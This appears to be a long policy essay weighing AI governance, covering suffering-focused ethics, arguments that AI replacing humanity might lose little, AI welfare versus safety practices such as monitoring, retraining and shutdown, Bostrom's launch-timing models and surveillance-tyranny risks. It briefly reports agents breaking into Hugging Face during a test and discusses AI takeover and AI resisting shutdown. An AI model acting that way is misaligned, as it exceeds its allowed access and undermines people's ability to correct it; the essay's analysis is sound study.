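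The same problem affects Brauner and Grosse-Holz's premise about powerless beings, such as AI systems that people use as tools. They expect that anyone who deliberately shapes the welfare of such beings will mostly try to make it good. That seems right, but powerful people might not bother to shape it at all.

Their next premise is about what would happen without humans. Suppose that human settlement of space would be bad, with a value of −1. If humanity died out, someone else might settle space instead, with probability p, and do x times as much harm. Extinction is then worth −p × x, so preventing it is still an improvement if

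p × x > 1

If humanity's future would be bad, and there is a 25% chance that aliens or a later species on Earth would take our place if we went extinct, then saving our future would be better only if theirs would be more than four times as bad, which few people could claim to know about aliens.

Human extinction would also leave wild animals suffering from hunger, disease and predators, and surviving humans might one day relieve that suffering. But they might instead take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. Even a one in a million chance that they fill a million planets with wildlife adds, in expectation, another Earth's worth of wild animals.

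Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that efforts to prevent extinction also tend to promote cooperation and prevent smaller disasters. This argument applies more strongly to governance than to technical safety research. If the United States and China learned to inspect each other's computing centres, for example, the habit of cooperating could help them deal with other dangers.

Together, these premises make a reasonable case for someone who weighs happiness and suffering about equally, but a weak one for someone who doesn't. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, in a response to the paper, describe several ways reducing extinction risk could be negative in expectation.

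The option to decide later whether humanity should continue is a weak reason to ensure its survival now, because a dystopia is the kind of society that can't or won't end itself. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* notes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves consider the argument weak. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a future worth 10 and a 30% chance of one worth −20, for an average of +1. If people would always end a bad future, the average would rise to +7. If they would end just one bad future in ten, it would rise only to +1.6.

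### Catastrophes that increase suffering

If AI causes human extinction, p is close to 1, because the AI would still be there to settle space. The condition p × x > 1 is then met, and preventing the catastrophe reduces suffering, if AI would do even slightly more harm than humans would.

No one knows whether the future saved would be good. Some suffering-focused writers tentatively expect AI with strange goals to cause slightly less suffering than humans, who like to create living things. But *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* reports researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems than human control. An AI that seized power might run enormous numbers of subordinate minds, with no reason to care how they felt and no public pressure to treat them well.

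Preventing a catastrophe is more clearly good when the catastrophe would stop short of extinction. If humanity is permanently disempowered, billions of people may live on under the control of an AI system that gives no weight to their welfare. Survivors of a collapse might also become crueller and pass on their values to a civilisation that later spreads through space.

A suffering-focused person has no simple reason to oppose governance. They should favour measures that prevent AI conflict, cruelty to digital minds and permanent tyranny, and care less about measures that only keep humanity alive. These aims can conflict, because reducing one risk can increase another and resources spent on one are not available for the rest (Knutsson, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, 2025). *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* concludes that some effort should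 go into improving the future, but it explicitly does not conclude that anyone should consider raising the risk of extinction.

### Whether AI could replace us without much loss

An asteroid large enough to kill all complex life would leave nobody to build a civilisation. A superintelligence that killed all humans might go on to build one of its own. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that the astronomical-waste argument, which treats extinction as the loss of nearly all future value, therefore doesn't carry over to AI. (He is not the Barnett who wrote about the off switch with Scher.)

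Barnett mainly addresses total utilitarians, who care how much well-being there is but not whose it is. He argues that they have no clear reason to prefer a human future to one run by "unaligned" AI, meaning AI that doesn't share human preferences.

He suggests that consciousness is probably not rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way. AI with goals that look pointless to us could still enjoy achieving them, much as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch. Since companies train AI largely on human writing, its preferences would probably resemble ours in some ways.

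Barnett also thinks humans set a low standard for AI to match. Few humans are total utilitarians, and most of the conscious beings they deliberately create are animals to eat. Someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy minds might do better with AI that had no attachment to meat or wilderness. He concludes that making AI share human preferences is plausibly about neutral in value for a total utilitarian. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he gives a further reason for doubting AI governance, which is that he already expects society to regulate technology too heavily.

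### Objections to the replacement argument

AI systems may not be conscious. Many people who fear superintelligence think of it as a powerful ability to achieve goals, and see joy, curiosity and friendship as separate things that humans happen to have. If they are right, the evolution of octopuses is irrelevant, because an AI could have the ability without the feelings. Competition might even remove feelings from minds that started with them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes Bostrom's scenario in which digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them do their jobs.

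Barnett answers that if what matters is satisfying preferences, consciousness may not be required. AI without preferences wouldn't want to take over. This is a good answer for people who hold that theory of value, but not for those who think a universe in which nobody feels anything is worthless, however many goals its machines achieve.

Another objection is that AI might be conscious and still create little of value. A civilisation that creates good lives on purpose could do far more good than one that produces happiness by accident. Suppose a unit of computing power yields 1 unit of well-being when used for ordinary work and 1,000 when used to create the best lives possible. A civilisation that devotes just 1% of its computing to the second purpose then produces about 11 times as much well-being as one that devotes none. Some humans would want to do this, but we don't know whether any unaligned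 AI would.

Barnett replies that AI trained on human ideas might want it more than humans do, and that happiness counts the same whether someone creates it for selfish or altruistic reasons. He may be right, but nobody has evidence about what such a system would want once it had power. He accepts that AI could turn out either better or worse than humans in this respect.

People can also reject the impartial standard. They might value human relationships, art and traditions, and hope that later generations will carry them on. Fanciullo notes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists think humanity's existence has value in itself, beyond the welfare of future people. Barnett calls it speciesist to prefer our own species, and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see how arbitrary they sound. The comparison has some force against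 valuing human genes but less against valuing friendship or justice, since someone can care about those wherever they occur and still doubt that an AI that had just killed everyone would preserve them.

The plainest objection is the killing itself. Barnett accepts that it would be a disaster for everyone alive, so he considers AI alignment clearly valuable. But he doesn't think it would be far worse than the deaths from ageing that billions of people face over the coming decades, and he opposes a long delay partly because advanced AI might prevent those deaths. This comparison leaves out the difference between being murdered and dying of old age. Most moral views treat killing someone as much worse than failing to save them.

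*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that if we could greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves, we should do so, even if different beings would then exist. Once people can design artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, its author, Shiller, thinks the decent thing is to let humanity die out and leave them its resources. But he rules out forcing this on anyone, and imagines people choosing to have artificial children, or each generation being smaller than the last. He also assumes that we would design our successors to live well. An AI takeover would meet neither condition, so his argument does not support one.

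This suggests that even a total utilitarian has a reason to want humans in control for now. If AI successors would be better, people could hand over to them later, but they couldn't undo a takeover. In the comments on his essay, Barnett answers that waiting isn't neutral, because people now alive will die and another generation will replace them anyway. He also says the argument assumes human values are special. Another commenter points out that keeping the option open only helps if humanity would eventually use it well. That limits the argument, but even a low chance that humanity would use the option well is better than no chance.

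### What replacement does to S

To see how much the argument matters, let k be the value of the AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of the human future it replaces. The long-term loss from a takeover is then 1 − k of that human future. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that k is 0 because the AI feels nothing, a 30% chance that it is 0.5, and a 20% chance that it is 1.5. The average is

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.45

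The expected loss is therefore 55% of what the astronomical-waste argument implies. If the human future is a trillion times as valuable as everything at stake for people alive today, 55% of it is still 550 billion times as valuable.

The long-term loss disappears only if k averages 1 or more, which is roughly what Barnett's claim of neutrality requires. Ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming that, because an average of 1 is a fairly specific estimate. k could be negative if the AI created mostly suffering, or far above 1 if it created happy minds much more efficiently than humans do. Small chances of such extreme values could determine the average.

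Someone who fully accepts Barnett's argument still has to consider the interests of living people, which support governance that imposes little burden more clearly than a long halt. The replacement argument therefore weakens the case for highly burdensome governance much more than the case for lighter measures.

### The interests of AI systems

If AI systems have interests, governance that keeps humans in control of them may wrong them. MINT Research's *AI Welfare* cites forecasts that give at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI already existed in 2025, and 50% that it will exist by 2050. It also notes that major governance plans almost entirely ignore digital minds, and that some American states have banned legal personhood for AI.

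Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims conclude in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) that there is a moderately strong tension between protecting humans and treating AI well. Safety researchers confine AI systems, monitor them, retrain them to change their goals, and shut them down. If someone did these things to an innocent person, we would call them imprisonment, surveillance, brainwashing and killing. Researchers also often deceive a model about its situation to see how it behaves when it is unaware of being tested. The tension depends on AI systems having interests, which nobody has established, but people would have to choose their safety measures before they knew.

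*AI Welfare Risks* makes a similar argument about two common practices. If AI systems have desires, restricting their behaviour could frustrate those desires, and training them by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and penalties, could harm them.

There is also some experimental evidence of a conflict in how to shape a model's character. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) finds a substantial trade-off between fine-tuning models towards beliefs and dispositions that would help them flourish, if they could have welfare, and fine-tuning them towards ones that lower the danger to humanity. The result depends on what the researchers think flourishing requires. The conflict would be smaller for a model that was content to accept correction, though some people would find it disturbing to create a mind that was happy to be shut down.

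Several proposals try to reduce the tension:

- **Do work that helps both sides.** *Understand, align, cooperate* argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect humans, and warns that people may miss these if they think only about trade-offs. Research into how models work could reveal both hidden plans and signs of distress.
- **Treat welfare as part of safety.** *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that welfare-like states affect how a system behaves, whether or not it is conscious. Developers would then have a reason to study these states even if they didn't care about the system for its own sake.
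- **Give AI systems limited legal rights.** Some respondents in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, suggested rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. AI with something to lose might prefer trade to rebellion. They also doubted that humans would grant costly rights unless they benefited too.
- **Build AI that isn't conscious.** *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that such AI would have no selfish moral reason to resist being shut down, and that people could test it harshly without ethical worries.

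Giving AI systems property rights could let them gradually acquire most of the world's wealth, which would disempower humans without any rebellion. To avoid building conscious AI, developers would need to know what produces consciousness. If they succeeded, any takeover would also be worse, since the AI successors would have no experiences that could offset the human loss.

The tension affects some kinds of governance much more than others. On most views, an agreement not to build superintelligence doesn't wrong the systems it prevents from existing. A regime that keeps trillions of conscious AI workers under permanent human control might commit a wrong larger than any in history, and that wrong would count among the harms of governance in the inequality. Governance meant to last should therefore include a way to find out whether AI systems have interests, and to change the rules if they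 do.

### Surviving and flourishing

Avoiding catastrophe leaves open how good the future will be. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates Surviving, which means avoiding a future of nearly zero value, from Flourishing, which is how good the future is if we survive. The philosopher thinks that Flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem, though probably the harder one to make progress on. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, express the idea as a product:

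expected value = chance of Surviving × value of the future if we survive

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and that the average future after that would be 30% as good as the best achievable one. The expected value is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the best. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it to 30%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 90%, even if the risk stayed the same.

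The suffering-focused challenge is that the average surviving future would be bad, so a higher chance of survival would make the expected value worse. Barnett would object to how the chance of survival is defined, because MacAskill counts a takeover by misaligned AI among the futures of nearly zero value.

A future could fall far short of the best one even without a tyrant or a disaster. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even an abundant future risks moral catastrophe, because a really good future is a narrow target. For example, a rich and free society might be wrong about which digital beings matter and mistreat most of its population without noticing. Someone who doubts that the target is so narrow, and thinks a world of comfortable, free people has most of the value of the best possible one, would put Flourishing much higher than 30% and care more about survival.

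Competition is another reason survival may not be enough. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they could support larger populations, so they tended to win fights over land. Digital minds might compete in the same way, and those that cared only about work or copying themselves might displace the rest.

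Assadi sees three ways to prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many states, or defences so good that a community can ignore its rivals. If at least one is necessary, the chance of an evolutionary future is no lower than the chance that none of them comes about. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a world government, a 30% chance of strong coordination if there isn't one, and a 20% chance of strong defences if there is neither. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%. Assadi leaves open how bad such a future would be, and warns that trying to prevent it could create other serious risks.

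Governance may also have a benefit that the inequality leaves out. Institutions that let states restrain an AI race could later let them restrain other kinds of competition, and so improve the future as well as save it. Some people would rather secure survival first and leave other decisions to later generations. That works if those generations are free to choose, but the first institution powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe may also determine who gets to choose afterwards.

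In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill describes "viatopia", a state from which society could guide itself towards a very good future without today's governments having to design a utopia. Existential risk would be low, and people with different moral views would thrive and make decisions together while keeping many possibilities open. For AI governance, this favours rules that people can revise, power shared among several countries, and open debate about what we owe AI systems. It counts against an inspectorate that answers to one government, even if that inspectorate is better at finding hidden chips.

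With the numbers above, a mechanism that raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95% is worth having only if the average value of a surviving future stays above about 28.4% of the best. A fall from 30% to 28.4% would cancel the whole gain, because 0.95 × 0.284 is about 27%, the same as 0.90 × 0.30.

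## What delay costs people alive now

In the inequality, C stands for the ordinary downsides of governance, and so far it has mostly meant money. If governance slows AI down, C may also include the deaths of people waiting for treatments that more capable AI would have found. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a ten-year halt would itself be a disaster.

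### What AI already does for medicine

AI already has medical benefits. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they reached a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

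Diagnosing disease is a long way from curing ageing. A correct diagnosis saves a patient only if a treatment exists, and many people die of age-related conditions that doctors can diagnose but can't reverse. Even Bostrom, who makes a detailed case against long delays, doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. His argument is about what superintelligence might do later, such as restoring old people to youthful health, and nobody knows whether it could. A halt on training more powerful models could also leave existing systems available.

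### The surgery analogy

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease may have only months to live. An operation could kill them today, but if it succeeds they gain many healthy years. They could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but they might die first.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. People would still die in accidents, for example, but only after about 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

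(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The limit is so high because the model assumes a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67%. In replies to readers, Bostrom says he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even if AI is quite dangerous.

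The comparison with never launching applies to a permanent ban, such as the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. Most proposals would only delay superintelligence, so their value depends mainly on how much safer a later launch would be.

### How long to wait

In the timing model, m0 is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m1 is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p0 and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. The delay that gives people now alive the most years on average is

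(1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the result is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch immediately.

If the risk falls by 10% a year (r is about 0.105), the best delay is about 0.7 years for a starting risk of 20% and about 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%.

In the formula, another year of research lowers the risk, but 2.5% of people die during that year and miss the launch. When the risk is 50%, a year of research lowers it by about five percentage points, which is well worth the wait. As the risk falls, each year of research reduces it by less. The two effects balance when the risk reaches 18.6%, so in both examples the model's best launch date comes while there is still nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

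With a starting risk of 50%, different delays give these results:

| Delay | People still alive at launch | Risk at launch | Average years left, counted from now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 18.6% | 910 |
| 20 years | 61% | 6% | 813 |
| 30 years | 47% | 2% | 668 |
| Never launch | – | – | 40 |

In the model, people alive now live almost as long on average with a 30-year delay as with an immediate launch, although the delay lowers the risk of extinction from 50% to 2%. The two options score almost the same because the model counts only how long those people live.

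The best delay is short when safety research is either very fast or very slow. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, the best delay for a starting risk of 50% is only 1.7 years, because by then little risk is left. If it removes 1% a year, launching immediately is best, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

The model makes waiting look worse than it is by assuming that 2.5% of people die every year from the start, more than three times the real rate. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population, because most people are far from old age. Using 0.75% in the formula raises the best delay from 0.7 to about 11 years at a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 to about 20 years at 50%. These longer delays are somewhat too high, because today's population will age and its death rate will rise, but the model's original delays are still so short partly because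 of the death rate it assumes.

### Discounting, risk aversion and the worse off

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table below gives the best delay after each addition, with safety research still removing 10% of the risk each year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
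| People discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. In the choice between launching now and never launching, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%.

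The better life would be after launch, the more people lose by waiting, but only up to a point, because they also want the best chance of reaching that life. With the 3% discount, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above about 34%, however good life after launch would be.

Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. To represent this, Bostrom assumes that doubling a life makes it only about 67% more valuable, a figure based on studies of how people value extra years. People with this preference would wait a little longer for a somewhat safer launch.

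He thinks giving priority to the worse off makes the best delay shorter. The old and the sick can't wait long, and the poor have less to lose. People in poor countries are younger on average, but they tend to have fewer years left than people in rich ones. He rejects the opposite view that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life. That view would favour the young, who can wait longer. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

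The argument from priority assumes that the worse off would get the treatments. Suppose only a tenth of people received the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40. The average would still rise as long as the risk was below 77%, but nine people in ten would face the danger and gain nothing. Giving priority to the worse off would then be a reason to wait, at least until governments had decided who would get the treatments.

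### A short pause just before launch

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Researchers can't test a system before it is built, and they may learn a lot quickly once it is. Bostrom therefore uses a more detailed model that separates the time until AGI is ready from a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. In this model, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year during the first 3.6 months of the pause and 25% a year during the next year. Over these 1.3 years, it removes nearly half of the risk present when the pause began. In one version, it removes less than a quarter of what is left over the following five years.

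This is why a short pause is often best in the model. Suppose AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause is about nine months. For a 50% risk it is 1.3 years, and for an 80% risk it is 2.2 years. For a 1% risk, it is best not to pause.

If society could also speed up the first stage, the best policy in the model at a risk of 20% or 50% would be to reach AGI as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a risk of 80%, the model gives no reason to hurry.

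This advice assumes that the burst of progress will come, which it may not. It also assumes that AGI stays harmless until someone deploys it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Rushing towards AGI is also dangerous if competition prevents the pause at the end, because society would then have given up the slower safety research for nothing.

Testing helps because people can decide when to launch based on the results. In Bostrom's version, a system that has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or an 80% risk. After a pass, there is an 83% chance that it is the safer kind, and after a failure, there is a 94% chance that it is the dangerous kind. But a pass is much less informative when the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, since it raises the chance that the system is the safer kind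 from 50% to only 53%.

In the example with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In other cases it shortens the pause, because reassuring results allow an earlier launch. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when a system fails.

### Wealth, growth and acceptable risk

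AI might also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long a society should go on using AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In an example described by Stanford's business school, the risk is 1% a year, or about one in three over 40 years. Jones finds that the answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

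Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units and that AI would make everyone ten times richer. Economists often assume every doubling of income adds the same value (logarithmic utility). Being ten times richer might then add 2.3 units, and people would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%. If extra income loses value faster, the same gain in income might add only 0.9 units, and unlimited wealth only 1. People would then accept a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, even for unlimited wealth.

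Jones finds a similar but larger contrast. In his models, people with logarithmic utility would accept a one in three chance of extinction for greater wealth alone. People who care less about extra consumption (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3) would accept 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even they would accept a risk of about 25%, because being killed by AI is no worse for someone alive today than dying of cancer.

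Aschenbrenner gives a different reason for caution about delay: slower growth can itself be dangerous. If people spend more on safety as they grow richer, faster growth raises the risk at first but gets humanity through the time of perils sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that faster progress reduces the time spent at each level of technology. If a level carries a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 39% over 50 years and about 22% over 25 years.

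Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in their 2025 version that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping technology in general. It applies less well to a halt on the most dangerous AI, since their 2024 result concerns speeding up every kind of technology at once. If most of the danger comes from a single step, such as launching the first superintelligence, taking that step sooner doesn't make it safer. Their argument still partly applies to a halt, which would slow research into vaccines and other protections because AI now does a growing share of that work. Aschenbrenner also allows that catastrophe may be unavoidable in the long run under some conditions, however fast the economy grows.

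### Consent and other values

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström accepts that superintelligence could greatly extend life if it went well, but rejects almost everything else about the timing models. He objects that they consider only people alive today, and count mostly those people's well-being rather than what they want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and finds it shocking that the paper presenting the models never mentions consent.

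In reply to similar complaints from readers, Bostrom said that he doesn't consider this moral view correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. That is a fair defence of studying it. The point about consent is harder to answer. The surgery analogy is weak here because a patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. A halt is also imposed on people who would rather take the gamble, including many who are dying, but the difference between killing people and failing to save them matters here too.

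Another objection follows from the model's own arithmetic. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years per person, the same as if a launch had a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Under the simplest model, both launches count as improvements because 42 is more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept the first. The second might be even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on, whereas the first would leave about 250 million people.

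Bostrom answers that the model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal results. These distinctions are reasonable, but they make the 97% figure of very little use in deciding what anyone should do.

The results also change a lot if people care about more than their own lifespans. A reader of Bostrom's paper recalculated the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. They could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

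Readers disagreed about whether people care that much. One noted that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change over many decades, while another cited falling birth rates and rising emissions. Bostrom accepts that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he notes that people also love their parents and thinks these effects roughly cancel out, though this covers only relatives who are already alive.

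If people in 1800, with 40 years left on average, had been offered a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 90% chance of extinction, then by the same reasoning they should have accepted, because the gamble is worth 140 years on average. We would then almost certainly not exist. Someone who considers only the interests of existing people can accept this conclusion, but many others will take it as evidence that such a view leaves out something important.

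### Other ways to live longer

Fewer people would die during a delay if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. If death rates halved, the best delay in the basic model would rise from 0.7 to 6.6 years at a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 to 15.3 years at 50%. Bostrom notes that the treatments wouldn't have to exist yet. If people were confident that doctors could slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they would lose less from a 50-year delay than they do now from a ten-year delay.

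Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, which is a serious gap in a paper about timing. In his replies to readers, he says that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason for any pause to come late. He also thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods can preserve people after death well enough for later technology to revive them. If so, some deaths during a delay might be reversible, though very few people choose to be preserved.

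Katja Grace, who writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, thinks people make the wrong comparison when they weigh a 10% chance of extinction against a 30% chance of utopia. Her analogy is driving to a new job at 200 miles an hour, with a 10% chance of dying on the way. Even if the job is worth having, the driver should compare that with driving at a normal speed. Similarly, she thinks people should compare today's way of building advanced AI with safer ways of getting the same benefits.

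This is a strong objection to choosing between launching now and never launching. It is weaker against the timing model, which compares earlier and later launches but still treats safety as mainly improving with time. In the basic model, people should wait nearly five years for a safer method that would halve a 20% risk, and longer with a realistic death rate.

One commenter on Grace's post doubts that a normal speed exists, because a pause could let a less responsible organisation build superintelligence first. They also think unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk, which would still be a large gain.

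### Governance that causes little or no delay

We can include delay in C by counting lives. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths and has an 80% chance of launching safely. A one-year delay would then lose about 50 million lives in expectation, and each percentage point of extinction risk would lose about 82 million, so the delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.6 points. A ten-year halt would have to lower it by at least 6 points, far more than the 0.85 points needed to justify a halt that costs 10% of GDP. The requirement would be much lower if superintelligence couldn't cure ageing, or if medicine could cure it without superintelligence.

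This cost applies only to governance that slows AI down. Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, better security and public funding for safety research need cause almost no delay. Inspectors can track chips without forbidding anyone to use them, and an off switch causes no delay until someone uses it. At the other extreme, the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would stop all training above a limit that existing models exceed, so it could delay superintelligence for as long as the treaty lasted.

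Bostrom expects a late pause to lower the risk much more than an early one of the same length, though he lists many ways any pause could go wrong. He thinks a pause is relatively attractive if the leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that any lead today is only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest computing centres were idle. A company three months ahead can't safely pause for 1.3 years on its own, so the pause his model often recommends would probably require states to prepare the inspections and the agreement in advance.

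## Whether strong governance would lead to tyranny

If states prepare inspections and agreements before anyone needs them, they also create a power that somebody could misuse. The objection to doing so has four premises:

1. To prevent AI catastrophe reliably, states need intrusive surveillance and worldwide enforcement.
2. Someone could capture that power.
3. With advanced AI, the captured regime could last for ever.
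4. Such a regime would be about as bad as the catastrophe.

These objectors fear stable totalitarianism. A totalitarian state forces its whole population into complete subservience, usually through mass violence, surveillance and an official ideology. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, calls such a state stable if it keeps control for centuries or millennia. Most totalitarian states so far have lasted only a few decades.

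The objection can succeed even if each of its steps is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that AI enforcement grows into worldwide surveillance, a 20% chance that someone then captures it, and a 50% chance that the captured regime never ends. Governance then adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3 percentage points to the probability of permanent tyranny. In the earlier example, governance was worth having if it added less than 3.75 points, so here it is narrowly worth having. Doubling any one of the three chances would raise the total to 6 points, and governance would no longer be worth having.

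### The High-tech Panopticon

The best-known description of surveillance strong enough to prevent any catastrophe is the "High-tech Panopticon" in Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. AI software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that, at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

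Bostrom offers this as an illustration of what states might need if almost anyone could cause mass destruction (his Type 1 vulnerability), though critics often treat it as his recommendation. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, and the police would have to stop every one of them beforehand.

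States in a dangerous race with each other need an agreement that each can verify. Bostrom doubts that watching citizens more closely would help, and thinks it could make things worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

Advanced AI currently looks much more like the race. A few companies train the most capable models in huge computing centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let anyone own up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring, so inspectors would have no reason to look at an ordinary person's computer. Intelligence agencies would still search for hidden chips, and companies would have inspectors on their premises. But this is much less intrusive than putting a camera around every neck, which is a good reason to reject, at least for now, the premise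 that prevention needs mass surveillance.

### If dangerous AI comes to need little hardware

This defence depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. After eight years, about 15 chips would be enough, just below the treaty's limit. To keep up, inspectors would have to lower the limit until it covered small businesses, university laboratories and eventually homes.

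Bostrom points out that restricting materials stops working once too much of the economy needs them or everyone already has them. If dangerous AI became cheap, the problem would change from a race between a few powerful organisations to thousands of people each being able to cause a disaster. His only general remedy for that is the kind of policing that the Panopticon illustrates.

States could slow the change by restricting research into more efficient training. They would then have to monitor what scientists work on and publish, and that monitoring is closer to what the objectors fear than counting chips is.

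Protective technology might make such policing unnecessary. Tabarrok (2022) argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that dangerous inventions usually have "antidotes". Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could protect people from engineered diseases without anyone watching every laboratory. He concludes that faster progress across many fields can lower the risk, because it shortens the time between a danger and its antidote. But people also have to make and distribute the antidote before somebody uses the weapon, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. Nobody knows what the antidote to superintelligence would be, unless it is another superintelligence that people can trust.

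Supporters of chip inspections should therefore say what they would do once inspecting chips is no longer enough to prevent catastrophe. They could let the regime lapse, having gained perhaps eight years for safety research, or extend it to everybody. A treaty could commit its members to letting it lapse by forbidding inspectors to enter homes without a warrant or monitor private communications, however the technology changes. That would limit the risk of tyranny but leave a higher risk of catastrophe later.

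### Who would control the enforcers

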